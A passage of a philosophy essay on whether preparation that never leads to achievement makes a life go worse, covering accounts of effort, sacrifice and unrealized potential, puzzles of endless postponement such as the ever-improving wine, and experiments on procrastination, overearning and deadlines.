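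Douglas Portmore thinks sacrifice matters rather than effort. In his example, Fred and Greg train equally hard for the Olympics and both win medals. Fred loves practising alone, but Greg would rather have been with his family. Portmore thinks the medal is worth more to Greg because he gave up more for it. On the view he calls Not-for-Naught, it is good in itself for a person if her sacrifices were not in vain.

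On Portmore's view, what is bad about never arriving depends on what the person sacrificed to prepare. The second composer enjoys her notebooks as much as the first enjoys writing and rehearsing, so she may have sacrificed nothing for them, and then nothing was in vain. The view fits people who spend their youth on something they hate for the sake of a later benefit. But it gives us very little to say about someone who prepares happily for sixty years, unless she gave up something else to do so, such as a family.

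If she did, we can still say that failing made the sacrifice pointless without saying it made her more miserable at the time. Portmore can count the benefit of redeeming a sacrifice from the day the person redeems it.

### Kauppinen's three factors

Kauppinen puts the value in the effort itself. He gives each event in a person's life a narrative value:

narrative value = contribution to her goals × value of those goals × how far she deserves to succeed

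An event can contribute to a goal a person has at the time or to one she takes up later, and its contribution is negative if it makes success harder. He includes the value of the goals because he thinks a life spent successfully counting blades of grass isn't the best kind of life for anyone. The last factor is how much a person deserves her success, which depends on how far she uses her abilities to get it, and this is where the two fossil hunters differ.

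Suppose that an opera is worth 10 and that the first composer deserves her success to degree 0.8. If her training and her writing each contributed half of what was needed, each period has a narrative value of 0.5 × 10 × 0.8 = 4. Opening night adds little, because narrative value comes from progress towards the goal. If she had died before the premiere, the staging would still have made her working years better, and Kauppinen wouldn't have to say that anyone is well off after death.

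The third composer's training contributed nothing to an opera, so its narrative value is 0 unless it helped with something else she did later. We might also give the second composer's training 0, but this depends on what "contribution" means. Kauppinen considers measuring it by how much an event raises the chance of success, but he isn't at all sure this gives the right results. If lessons in composition raise the chance of an opera from 5 percent to 40, they do so in all three lives, whatever happens afterwards. But Kauppinen thinks failure can waste a person's efforts, so he needs to count what the lessons actually led to.

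Even then, multiplying by zero gives zero, which is also the narrative value of an event unrelated to any goal. To say that the second composer's story goes badly, and doesn't just go nowhere, we need events that set her back. Her postponements are the obvious candidates. Suppose each decision to learn another style instead of starting contributes −0.1. If she deserves success to degree 0.3 at twenty-five, a postponement at that age has a narrative value of −0.1 × 10 × 0.3 = −0.3. At fifty-five, when she deserves it to degree 0.9, the same decision has a value of −0.9. So the better prepared she is, the worse it is for her to go on preparing, which seems right.

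The formula has trouble with long preparations that succeed. If the contributions of all the steps add up to 1, the first composer gets 8 points for the opera whether it took two years or twenty. If every necessary step counts in full, each extra step adds points, so the slowest route is best. The first reading is therefore safer. Kauppinen admits that there is no algorithm for working out the factors and offers the formula only as a heuristic for comparing lives.

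His view implies that later failure can make past training worse for the person at the time, and he accepts this. Bradley raised another problem for the view, about choice. Suppose that at sixty the composer can either write the opera or teach. Writing it would make her remaining years worth 9 and add 4 to the value of her past. Teaching would make her remaining years worth 11. Her whole life goes better if she writes, by 13 to 11, but her future goes better if she teaches. Bradley thinks that in such cases there would be no single answer to what is in her interest.

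Kauppinen replies that how much weight she gives to her whole life is partly up to her, although she should give it more weight the more closely she is psychologically connected to her earlier self. He also accepts that which plan is better may change just because time passes. The plan that ended in an opera was better when she was twenty and her whole life was ahead of her, but it isn't at sixty if she cares mostly about what is still to come. He thinks someone who can foresee this would be wise to commit herself early, perhaps by signing a contract with an opera house.

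### An atomism that looks back and ahead

Hersch and Weltman want the sum without letting the future change the past. They divide well-being at a moment into three parts:

- *Discrete* well-being is what the moment contains by itself, such as pleasure.
- *Retrospective* well-being comes from how the present looks in light of what has already happened, like the lasting benefit of a Nobel Prize.
- *Expectational* well-being comes from what she expects, or could reasonably expect, to happen later.

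Most of the singer's 7 points go to her performing, which is better in light of her training. Some could go to the training, but only because she could expect it to lead to performing.

Suppose the three composers each start with the usual total of 36. A composer gets 1 point for each decade in which she expects to write an opera, and 1 point for each decade from the one in which she writes it onward. The first composer gets 2 points while she trains and 4 afterwards, for a total of 42. The third gets 2 points, for a total of 38. The second spends sixty years expecting to write her opera the next year, so she gets 6 points and ties with the first at 42.

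To avoid this, an atomist can count only *reasonable* expectations. Hersch and Weltman leave this choice to each theory of well-being, but it matters a great deal here. By the time she is sixty, the composer has plenty of evidence that she isn't going to start. If the value of her reasonable expectation halves in each decade after the first two, it adds about 2.9 points, and her total is just under 39, well below the first composer's but still a little above the third's. An atomist could also say that it is bad for her at seventy to be someone who has trained for fifty years and written nothing, which would lower her total further.

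At twenty-five, the second composer's training was as good for her as the first composer's, because both could reasonably expect to write an opera. Hersch and Weltman think this is the right result. They point out that nobody would fire an investment banker for making good investments that unluckily failed. An ant that stores food for the winter acts sensibly even if a freak accident destroys the food. They conclude that work can make the success it leads to more valuable, but not the other way around.

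The comparison with investments is less helpful than it looks, because whether an effort was sensible and whether it was good for the person are different questions. We don't blame the banker, but his clients still lost their money. Similarly, Kauppinen can agree that the unlucky athlete trained sensibly.

It is also unclear why the past should count in a way that the future doesn't. Hersch and Weltman say that when someone wins a prize, it is a *present* fact that she worked for it. But if she is going to win next year, that seems to be a present fact too, just as it was already a fact in 1824 that the symphony Beethoven had finished would be his last. They could answer that only the past is settled, but then their theory of well-being would rely on a theory of time.

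Dorsey describes Albert, a physicist who dies a year before he would have finished his life's research. Joan, one of his students, completes it for his sake, and Dorsey thinks this makes Albert's life better. Hersch and Weltman reply that Albert had trained able students and built the tools they needed, so he could already expect someone to finish the work. But they would have to say that if a strange accident had stopped Joan, Albert's life would have been no worse, and they accept that this doesn't fully match Dorsey's intuition.

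So it matters to atomists whether a composer puts off her opera or dies before she can begin. If the second composer had died at forty, on the morning she really meant to start, she would have lost the good decades ahead of her, but her training would have been as good as the first composer's. If she lives to eighty without starting, an atomist can say her failure was bad for her from about the time she should have stopped expecting to succeed.

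## Potential that is never realized

If the second composer had died at forty, her friends would have mourned the opera she never wrote as well as the decades she lost. The explanations so far, however, rely on things that happened, such as her training, what came of it and what she could reasonably expect. Masny (2023), in *Wasted Potential*, calls this the orthodox view and rejects it. On his Dual Theory, how good a life is for someone depends on both her well-being and how far she realized her potential.

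(Most philosophers use "how good a life is for someone" and "lifetime well-being" for the same thing. Masny separates them, and keeps "well-being" for the value of what actually happened.)

### Sophie Germain and Billy

Masny's main example is Sophie Germain, a French mathematician of the early nineteenth century. She came from a wealthy Parisian family, and had close relationships, refined pleasures and important achievements. But her parents tried to discourage her from mathematics. As a woman she couldn't attend the École Polytechnique or the meetings of the Academy of Sciences, and other mathematicians regularly ignored her work. Her life seems heartening because so much in it was good, and tragic because she could have done much more.

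Masny thinks that both reactions last however long we consider the case, and he calls this deep evaluative ambivalence. Ordinary mixed feelings can be resolved. A hedonist may be unsure what to make of a life with a lot of joy and a lot of suffering, but her ambivalence ends once she has worked out the balance. The two judgements about Germain are both about her whole life, and adding up its good and bad events doesn't remove either of them.

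Masny considers several other explanations. Perhaps Germain's life only makes a worse story, which is an aesthetic defect. Perhaps it was worth living but not worth creating, a distinction philosophers draw when they ask whether extra people make the world better. He rejects both because it strikes him that things went badly *for Germain*. He doesn't think her disappointments explain this reaction either, since her life was rich in everything that theories of well-being count as good.

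A subtler explanation is that we correctly judge both that Germain's well-being was high and that it was lower than it could have been. The comparison needn't make her life any worse, just as an excellent dinner is no worse because the restaurant next door serves a better one.

Masny responds with an example in which you overhear a woman in a café saying that her son Billy hardly ever leaves the house or talks to anyone, and isn't interested in anything, though lately he seems attached to his brother. You would probably think Billy's life is mediocre. Then you realize he has a severe cognitive impairment, and that his bond with his brother is probably as good as it could be. Masny thinks Billy's life now seems less bad for him. Since you have learned nothing new about his level of well-being, what was possible for him must affect how good his life is.

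Much of the argument depends on this case, which has other explanations. People often judge how someone is doing by what they expected. They say that a man is doing well for ninety without thinking that being ninety makes his life better, and "Billy is doing well" may be the same sort of remark. The attachment may also have taken Billy more effort than it would take another boy, and if so, you *have* learned something about what actually happened.

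### What a parent would wish for

Masny also uses the crib test, in which you imagine looking at your newborn baby and ask what you wish for the baby's own sake. Most people would wish for love, achievement and pleasant experiences. Masny thinks they would also wish for the child to realize her potential, and that a child who could do more needs more of the other goods to have an excellent life. He imagines that Germain's sister Angelique had exactly as much well-being as Sophie but no extraordinary talent for mathematics. Sophie's life seems worse to him.

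But a parent may want her child to use her gifts because gifted people who use them usually live better. To separate this reason from a concern for potential itself, we have to hold well-being fixed, and then the wish becomes odd. A parent who knew that her daughter's life would go only moderately well, talented or not, would have to hope that she wasn't talented.

### Measuring the gap

Masny takes a person's potential to be the highest level of well-being that was possible for her. He settles the details with cases:

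- Potential belongs to the individual, not the species. Otherwise it would be tragic for all of us that we never won as many basketball championships as Michael Jordan.
- It is the most a person could have had, not what she could *easily* have had. Germain could not easily have achieved more, because the prejudice against her was so entrenched.
- It doesn't depend on what she believed. Germain probably never knew how much more she could have done.
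- Reaching it must not require a direct or significant change in her constitution. Billy could have been born without his impairment, but Masny sets that possibility aside.

Masny then compares two ways of combining potential with well-being. The Addition Model adds value to a life for realized potential, while the Subtraction Model, which he prefers, subtracts value for unrealized potential. On the Addition Model, a life with no good in it and a little pain could be worth living if the person could never have had a much better one. The Subtraction Model rules this out, but it implies that a life with some positive well-being may not be worth living, which Masny accepts. He imagines Eve, who could qualify for the Olympic marathon but skips the trials and narrowly wins a small local race. He thinks the waste overshadows the win, though she is still better off for having run.

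Masny doesn't fix the size of the penalty. Fletcher (2024), in *Not Living My Best Life*, a reply to Masny, illustrates the theory by taking off one point for every point of unrealized well-being. If *W* is well-being and *P* is potential, the value of the life is then *W* − (*P* − *W*), or 2*W* − *P*. For readers who can't accept that a life with positive well-being might not be worth living, Masny offers *W*²/*P*, which always falls as the gap grows but never drops below zero. With Fletcher's invented numbers, the two formulas give:

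| | Well-being | Potential | 2*W* − *P* | *W*²/*P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germain | 10 | 25 | −5 | 4 |
| Billy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |

A person has only one maximum, so *P* is the same in every life she could lead. As long as her well-being is positive, both formulas therefore rank her possible lives exactly as well-being alone would, which Masny doesn't mention. Unrealized potential can still make Germain's life worse than Angelique's, or move a life below the point at which it is worth living.

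### Animals, careers and death

Masny thinks that the theory solves a problem about animals. He assumes that the same theory of well-being applies to all creatures, a view that Eden Lin defends in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018). If the level of well-being that makes a life worth living is low enough for a contented mouse to reach, a short and monotonous life like the mouse's would also be worth living for a typical human. If the level is high, few animals have lives worth living, and we might have a reason to let their species die out.

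Separate thresholds for humans and animals also cause trouble. Suppose a life is worth living above 0 for humans and above −10 for animals. Ada, a human at −1, then has a life not worth living, and Fido, a dog at −9, has a life worth living. Yet Fido has less well-being, so an egalitarian would have a reason to take some from Ada and give it to him. The Dual Theory needs only one threshold. A mouse with a well-being of 2 and a potential of 3 scores 1, while a human with a well-being of 2 and a potential of 25 scores −21. But this works only with the harsher formula, because *W*²/*P* puts every life with positive well-being above zero.

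Masny also applies the theory to the shape of a life. He imagines two careers for a philosopher called Adam. In one, Adam writes his best article just after graduate school and his work slowly declines. In the other, he starts with an ordinary article and steadily improves. Masny thinks the improving career is better. An early masterpiece shows that Adam could already do great work, so every lesser paper afterwards falls short of his potential. If he improves, his abilities presumably grow along with his work. But a rising career isn't always better than a declining one. Athletes and mathematicians often peak early, but they waste little potential if they can no longer do what they did at twenty-five. Dorsey's two people on pleasure machines don't differ in potential, so Masny counts their lives as equally good.

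The explanation has a flaw, because Masny's theory as he defines it makes the two careers equally good. He stipulates that Adam's lifetime well-being is the same in both. Adam's potential is also the same if it is the best life he could have had, because both careers are open to him. Masny could say that the early achiever was born with different gifts, but then he would be comparing two people. Otherwise he has to let potential vary with what happens to Adam, and he does speak of Adam's "momentary potential", which can rise and fall.

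Many philosophers think an early death is bad because it deprives a person of the life she would otherwise have had. Masny treats this as one case of unrealized potential. He compares being run over by a bus with failing to catch one, because both make us miss opportunities, though death makes us miss all of them.

### The composers again

Suppose each of the three composers could have had a life worth 48. They all have the usual 36 points of well-being, so on the one-for-one formula each life is worth 72 − 48 = 24. The Dual Theory explains why the second composer's life might seem disappointing, but it implies that the life of the composer who staged her opera is equally disappointing. If the finished opera adds 4 points to her well-being, her life is worth 80 − 48 = 32, so the theory doubles the existing 4-point difference in well-being to an 8-point difference in the value of the lives.

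It also gives the second composer no credit for keeping her options open. Her notebooks preserve her ability to write an opera, but the 48 already includes the life in which she writes one. Her life is measured against her potential, so preserving that potential without using it adds nothing.

On the momentary reading, preserving potential makes a life worse. Suppose the composer who keeps studying becomes more able, so that over the six decades she *could* be at 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, a total of 45. Her actual total is 36, which leaves a gap of 9, so her life is worth 27. The composer who gave up music has the same actual total, but her skills rust, so her momentary potential might be only 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7, a total of 39. Her gap is 3 and her life is worth 33. This captures something, because the more the studying composer can do, the stranger it is that she doesn't do it, but it also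 implies that she could improve her score by forgetting what she knows.

### Would it be kind to limit someone's potential?

Masny accepts part of this consequence. He thinks that, for a life that goes the same way, it would be better for the person to have had less potential. With well-being at 10, the one-for-one formula gives 8 when potential is 12, 2 when it is 18 and −5 when it is 25. The gentler formula gives 8.3, 5.6 and 4.

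He denies that we could therefore benefit a musician by removing gifts she will never use. Taking away her abilities after she is born, like banning her from playing, settles which of her possible lives she gets, and the better ones still count as lives she could have had. But this answer relies on a potential fixed from birth, while his account of Adam seems to need one that changes. He could try to keep both by defining a person's potential at fifty as the most she could have managed at that age on any path open to her from birth. Ageing would lower this potential because it happens on every path, and an accident wouldn't, but Adam's two careers would again come out equal.

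Masny's answer also allows for lowering a person's potential before birth, although he doesn't discuss this. Suppose Germain's parents had known that their society would never let her use her talent, and could have had the same daughter without it. If her well-being would have been the same, the theory implies that lacking the talent would have been better for her, which is an uncomfortable conclusion about a victim of prejudice. Masny can reply that opening the Academy would help her more. Raising her well-being from 10 to 20 would raise the value of her life from −5 to 15, while lowering her potential from 25 to 12 would raise it only to 8. He can add that talent usually improves the life a person actually has, so nobody could be confident that a child would be better off without it.

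This second reply is weaker than it looks. On the one-for-one formula, each extra point of potential has to bring more than half a point of well-being to be worth having. Someone with twice Germain's potential and twice her well-being would have 50 points of potential and 20 of well-being, and that life would be worth −10, which is worse than Germain's. Masny thinks that people generally realize their potential to a similar extent, and that human lives close to the maximum are extremely rare. So if most people realize less than half of their potential, more gifted people would usually have worse lives. A smaller penalty would make this less likely, and *W*²/*P* avoids it entirely, since doubling both numbers doubles the value from 4 to 8. But Masny's solution for the mouse doesn't work with that formula.

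Masny also gives a positive argument, based on Michael Jordan, who retired in 1998 after his sixth championship. Jordan has said this is maddening because he felt his team could have won a seventh. Masny thinks Jordan would be glad to learn that he couldn't have, perhaps because his body would have given out, and takes this as a sign that lower potential is in one respect better for us. But Jordan might be glad simply because he could stop regretting it. *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion* points out that people's unfulfilled desires to realize what they take to be exceptional potential are very likely to lower their well-being, and the orthodox view can count that loss.

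### Fletcher's and Zhou's objections

Fletcher tests the theory on someone with nothing to regret. Megan has a good life before anyone has invented soccer. Nobody ever knows that she could have been its greatest player, which would have made her life far better. Her sister Twegan is the same except for some small difference that would have kept her from succeeding at it. Their friend Fregan has a little more well-being than either. Fletcher's numbers are:

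| | Well-being | Potential | 2*W* − *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan | 10 | 25 | −5 |
| Twegan | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Fregan | 12 | 20 | 4 |

Fletcher thinks it is reasonable to be indifferent between the sisters' lives and to prefer Fregan's to both. A smaller penalty can put Fregan first. If each unrealized point subtracts only a quarter of a point, Fregan gets 10, Twegan 9.5 and Megan 6.25. But no penalty, however small, can give the sisters equal scores.

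Masny could exclude Megan by counting only talents that the person has discovered, but this would also exclude many of the women who were told they were incapable of excellence, and he rightly wants to count them. He could instead count only potential that other people wrongly blocked. Germain would then have a complaint that Megan lacks, but it would be about injustice, and it is unclear why injustice should make the gap itself bad for Germain.

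Fletcher also uses the ambivalence as an objection to Masny. The Dual Theory combines well-being and unrealized potential into one verdict, so either the ambivalence disappears or it survives because we still notice both. If noticing two facts is enough to explain the ambivalence, the orthodox view can explain it too, since Germain's life went well and could have gone better. Masny's best response is probably to give up the claim that ambivalence favors his theory and rely on the cases of Billy and Angelique instead.

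Fletcher's remaining objection is that, under the Dual Theory, we could almost never know that a life went well, because we would have to know the best life open to that person. Masny anticipated this and answered that the orthodox view also gives only rough guidance, since nobody could report their lifetime total of pleasure. Fletcher replies that the Dual Theory makes the problem far harder. The gentler formula helps because we could know that a life was worth living without knowing its potential, though we would still need to know its potential to know how good it was.

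In *Well-being, Meaning, and Wasted Potential*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Zhou (2024) argues that wasted potential is nothing more than lost meaning. Zhou follows Susan Wolf, who thinks a life is meaningful when a person actively engages with worthwhile projects. Germain had plenty of well-being but less meaning than she might have had, and Zhou thinks this imbalance explains our mixed feelings. It may well explain some of them, but Germain's mathematics probably gave her more meaning than Angelique had. Her meaning was low only compared with what she *could* have had, so we still have to ask whether an unrealized possibility makes a life worse. Masny's notion of potential also covers pleasure and friendship, and someone can waste a chance of those without losing a worthwhile project.

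Zhou also objects that it is indeterminate which possible life should set the standard. Germain might have been a great mathematician, the best cook in town, or a contented person with many hobbies. Masny's definition does select one standard, the highest well-being she could have had, although we may not know which life would have provided it. Zhou also imagines two lives for Eve. In one she never reaches the Olympics but has hobbies and friends, and in the other she is an Olympic runner with little else. Zhou complains that the theory penalizes the amateur. By Masny's standard, however, the amateur's life is closer to her potential if it has more well-being. Masny stresses that potential includes relationships and pleasure, and that someone just above average at running may do best to live a more balanced life.

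Another objection is that the theory counts the same loss twice. When Germain loses a chance to do mathematics, her well-being falls and the gap grows, so on the one-for-one formula each lost point counts as two. Zhou doesn't think this is a mistake, and the arithmetic is sound. But the theory needs an independent reason to count the loss a second time, and the crib test doesn't clearly supply one.

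### Idlers and strivers

Someone can waste potential without wasting any effort. Suppose a gifted idler and a striver of modest talent both have a well-being of 20. The idler could have had 40, while the striver could have had at most 22 and spent twenty years on something she never achieved. The one-for-one formula, which subtracts unrealized potential from well-being, makes the idler's life worth 0 and the striver's 18. If we instead ignore potential and subtract 0.1 for each year of wasted effort, the idler's life is worth 20 and the striver's is still worth 18.

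The two explanations also differ in how they group the ways of not arriving. The size of the gap doesn't depend on whether a composer died young, was censored or kept putting off starting. It doesn't depend on any particular aim either, so a composer who gives up opera for teaching may realize as much of her potential as if she had stayed with opera. Whether her effort was wasted does depend on what she was working towards, or at least on whether her work led to something worthwhile.

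Suppose someone convinces the second composer, at eighty, that she never had the talent to write an opera worth hearing, and that filling notebooks was as good a life as she could have had. On Masny's theory this is good news, like Jordan learning that he couldn't have won a seventh championship. But her sixty years of preparation were no less wasted, and she now knows they could never have led to the opera she wanted.

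## Why each postponement can look reasonable

The second composer spent sixty years getting ready without ever deciding to. After her training, she decided each year to begin the opera the next year, and each decision may have looked sensible at the time. Philosophers have studied an extreme version of her situation, in which every delay really is an improvement but delaying every time leads to the worst possible result.

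### A wine that gets better forever

Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad. In a 1983 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the philosopher John Pollock imagines a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asks when we should drink it.

Suppose that the wine is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) if we open it on day *n*, and nothing if we never open it. It is then worth 0.5 on day 1, 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99. Waiting one more day always adds something:

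(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) − *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))

So opening the bottle today is never better than waiting until tomorrow. But someone who waits every day never drinks the wine, and would have done better to open it on any day, including the first.

A merchant could even make money from her by storing the bottle and charging her, each day, half of what that day's wait is worth. Every day this looks like a bargain. The gains from day 1 onwards add up to ½, so the fees add up to ¼, and she ends with no wine and less money than she started with. Philosophers call this a money pump, and people who fall for one usually have circular preferences. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, which gives a general account of such puzzles, points out that here the person's preferences have no obvious defect.

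The philosopher Cliff Landesman raised a similar problem in 1995 about a charitable trust. Suppose a trust has $1 million, saving a life costs $5,000, and the fund grows 5 percent a year faster than that cost. The trustees could save 200 people now, 210 next year, or about 26,000 in a century. If they always wait for the larger number, they save nobody. (Artificial agents could make the same mistake, and *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes one that never taps a reservoir because it acts as if it had forever.)

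One solution is to settle for good enough. Someone who can accept losing 1 percent of the most the wine could ever be worth should drink it on day 99. This differs from buying the first decent sofa a person sees, which may be the best option because it saves a month of shopping. Waiting for the wine has no downside, so the drinker has to choose day 99 knowing that day 100 would be better. The choice is a little arbitrary, but she can't drink the wine without making one like it.

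The trust is a harder case because the good it could eventually do has no limit. Opening the wine on day 99 gives up at most 1 percent of its value, but whenever the trustees spend the money, they give up almost all the good they could have done by waiting longer. It isn't clear, then, what "good enough" would mean for them.

Pollock himself later gave up on finding the best plan. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) argues that the best plan can't be defined in a way that would make finding it the aim of rational decision-making, and he describes planning as a process without a precise target. That seems right about most planning. But accepting it doesn't get the bottle open, because anyone who keeps looking for a better plan will always find one, which is to open the bottle a day later.

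The other solution is to bind oneself to a date. The usual example is Satan's apple, one of the puzzles in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She enjoys every slice, and God will expel her from the garden only if she eats infinitely many. Eating any one slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she should eat it. She reasons this way about every slice, eats them all and is expelled.

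If Eve could bind herself in advance, she would choose some large finite number of slices, so she could enjoy the apple and stay in the garden. Arntzenius and his colleagues argue that if a way of making decisions leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, that doesn't count against it. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) replies that this principle has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it. Even a wine drinker who can commit herself to any day has no best day to commit to, so she also needs to settle for one that is good enough.

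### When to stop getting ready

The puzzles depend on unlimited time and no risk. Someone who knows she will die tomorrow should drink the wine today, and even a small risk of losing the wine means there is a best day to drink it. If there is a one in a thousand chance each day that someone breaks the bottle, the best day is day 31.

The same reasoning applies to an opera. Suppose that if a composer begins after *n* years of preparation, the opera will be worth 100 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) to her. Each year closes a fifth of the gap between what she can do now and the best she could ever do. Suppose also that each year she has a 5 percent chance of losing the opportunity for good, perhaps because she falls ill or the opera house closes. A plan to begin after *n* years then has an expected value of

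*V*(*n*) = 0.95ⁿ × 100 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

If the opportunity is still open in year *n*, she should wait another year only if next year's opera, after allowing for the risk, is worth more than this year's. Writing *x* for 0.8ⁿ, this means:

95 × (1 − 0.8*x*) > 100 × (1 − *x*)

which simplifies to 24*x* > 5, or *x* > 0.208. After seven years *x* is 0.210, so she should wait. After eight it is 0.168, so she should begin.

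| Years of preparation | Value of the opera if she begins | Chance the opportunity is still open | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.8 | 86% | 41.8 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 77% | 52.0 |
| 8 | 83.2 | 66% | 55.2 |
| 12 | 93.1 | 54% | 50.3 |
| 20 | 98.8 | 36% | 35.4 |
| 30 | 99.9 | 21% | 21.4 |

Both mistakes are costly. Beginning after three years loses about 13 points compared with the best plan, and waiting for thirty loses about 34.

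The right date depends heavily on the risk. At a risk of 1 percent a year she should begin in year 14, and at 20 percent in year 3. With no risk she should wait forever, as in the wine example.

The model also shows why she might not notice her mistake. Waiting one more year in year 8 loses her about 1 point out of 83. Waiting in any later year loses her more than that, but always less than 5 points. If she looks only at how good the opera would be, she sees no loss, because it improves every year. But if she could see in year 8 that she would wait another twenty-two years, she would be comparing 83 points with 32.

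Other people's successes may mislead her too. About one composer in five still has the opportunity after thirty years, and those composers will write better operas than those who began in year 8. The other four never write one, and she is less likely to hear about them.

Even without miscalculating, the composer could put off starting if she gives extra weight to whatever happens now, which economists call present bias. Suppose that getting started takes an effort worth 20 points, and that she counts everything after this year at four-fifths of its value. In year 30, beginning now is worth −20 + 0.8 × 99.9, or 59.9. Beginning next year is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × (99.9 − 20), or 60.7. She therefore prefers next year and sincerely intends to start then. With these numbers she makes the same choice every year, though someone who weighed all years alike would have begun in year 9.

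### Putting off what people enjoy

Present bias explains why people put off unpleasant things. It doesn't explain why they also put off things that they would enjoy immediately.

*Procrastination of enjoyable experiences* (Shu and Gneezy, 2010) reports five experiments. According to the summary in *Someday Never Comes*, people visiting a city for two weeks saw more of its sights, on average, than people who had lived there for a year. People were also less likely to use a café gift certificate that expired in two months than one that expired in three weeks. The same was true of film tickets with later expiry dates, and people procrastinated more when they had more tickets.

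The comparison between tourists and residents is weak evidence on its own, because tourists came to see the sights and residents may have come for a job. The certificates are better evidence, since a later expiry date can only give people more chances to use them. People don't foresee the effect. In a draft quoted in Gift Shop (2009), Shu and Gneezy write that people with more time expect to be *more* likely to do the enjoyable thing, and suggest this is because they believe the future will be less busy than the present. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but others have found related effects.

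One reason is that people save good things for a special occasion. UCLA Anderson Review's *Indulging in Future Bias* describes work by Shu and Marissa Sharif in which people who think of something as special hold out too long for the right moment to enjoy it. Jacqueline Rifkin and Jonah Berger argued in 2021 that this can happen even with ordinary things. Someone passes up one chance to open an ordinary bottle of wine, begins to think of the bottle as special because she has saved it, and then needs a better occasion than the one she passed up. Unlike Pollock's wine, hers doesn't improve while she waits, so the delay only raises her standard for drinking it.

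Hagen and O'Brien (2025), in *Lost time undermines return behavior*, found something similar when people had gone a long time without an enjoyable experience. They asked 1,000 American adults to think of two friends they felt equally close to and would find equally easy to text, one they had texted about a week earlier and one they had texted about a year earlier. Participants then chose between texting a friend and doing a longer, more boring task alone. Sixty-three percent chose to text when the friend was the one from a week earlier, compared with 46 percent when it was the one from a year earlier. Of those who avoided texting the friend from a year earlier, 92 percent said they were waiting for the right time, although they didn't enjoy the wait.

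An earlier experiment with 200 students gave a similar result, which only just reached statistical significance. The students who thought of a neglected friend were also less happy afterwards, at 3.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.3 for the others.

In another of Hagen and O'Brien's experiments, 599 people were still looking forward to something the pandemic had stopped them doing, such as travelling or going to a concert. Without a writing prompt, 64 percent said they would pass up a good opportunity and wait for a better one. This fell to 51 percent among those who first wrote about how any occasion can be special, while writing about how a long gap can feel short made no difference. This suggests that people waited because they wanted the occasion to make up for the delay, in which case each delay gives them a reason to wait longer.

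Most of the experiments asked people what they intended to do. Hagen and O'Brien also allow that waiting might lead to a better experience or a better memory later, so they don't claim that the people who waited were wrong overall.

### Earning more chocolate than anyone can eat

People can also prepare too much because they never ask how much is enough. Christopher Hsee and three colleagues tested this in *Overearning* (2013). According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with the sound of sawing wood. Some earned a chocolate for every 20 presses and others for every 120. They then had time to eat the chocolates, and knew from the start that they couldn't take any home. Each phase lasted five minutes, according to a description of the procedure quoted by MindBlog (2013).

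The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low earners earned 2.5. At 20 presses per chocolate for high earners and 120 for low earners, the high earners pressed the button about 214 times and the low earners about 300. A high earner needed only 86 presses for the chocolates she ate, while a low earner would have needed 516 for the same number. So how much people worked depended far less than it should have on how much they needed to work. Hsee and his colleagues conclude that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough.

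In a second experiment, participants earned jokes and then had to read all of them in three minutes. The best number was about 6.6, because with more, the jokes went by too fast to enjoy. Participants earned 11.3 on average. Those who were first asked how many jokes they wanted earned only 6.9 and were significantly happier at the end.

Zeelenberg, Seuntjens and colleagues (2020), in *When enough is not enough*, also found overearning in a laboratory study of 153 people, especially among the greedier ones. They then tested 185 people, 133 of whom came back for a second session, where they overearned less but still overearned. *Mind over money* (2026) reports that reminders of money increase overearning and that eight minutes of guided meditation make people less sensitive to those reminders.

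The experiment leaves out the most important part of the composer's problem, which is that her preparation has no fixed end. The participants wasted some effort pressing the button, but they all got to the chocolate because the researchers ended the earning phase after five minutes. Hsee doesn't claim that his results apply directly to real life.

In experiments published in 2006, Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that people's guilt about choosing pleasure over work faded with time, while their sense of having missed out by choosing work grew. In the long run, people came to regret being too sensible. This fits the composer's story, but regret isn't a good measure of how well a life went. A retired surgeon may wish she had taken more holidays even if her life was better because she didn't. People may also forget how tired or short of money they were when they chose to work.

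None of these researchers measured how well anyone's life went as a whole, and small delays may tell us little about that. A composer might let a café certificate expire and put off visiting the city's museums because she is hurrying to finish her second act, the work she cares about most.

### Whether setting a date helps

If the trouble is that each delay looks harmless, a fixed date, like Kauppinen's contract with an opera house, seems the obvious remedy. For a long time, the best-known evidence that fixed dates help was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In one of its studies, sixty people had three weeks to proofread three documents. Those with weekly deadlines made 136 corrections on average, compared with 71 for those with a single deadline at the end.

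Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated the study and report in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, then analysed data files that Hyndman had received in 2006 and concluded that someone had tampered with the data or fabricated them. For example, 18 of the 20 people with a single deadline had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three documents. Wertenbroch says that he never had access to the data. Ariely has written that the data contained serious anomalies and that his records aren't sufficient to answer the questions about them. By the end of August 2026 the two had asked the journal to retract the paper, and the process was still under way.

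*Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) found that many students wanted to set their own deadlines, but that these deadlines didn't make them more likely to complete the tasks. So people seem to know that they procrastinate, but the remedy they choose doesn't help much.

This is consistent with the result about gift certificates. A certificate that expires in three weeks is worthless after that, but a composer who misses a deadline she set herself can still write the opera the following year. A deadline probably helps more when missing it has consequences, as it does under a contract. But the evidence for this comes from cafés and cinemas, where people were putting off something pleasant and easy.

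### When waiting is right

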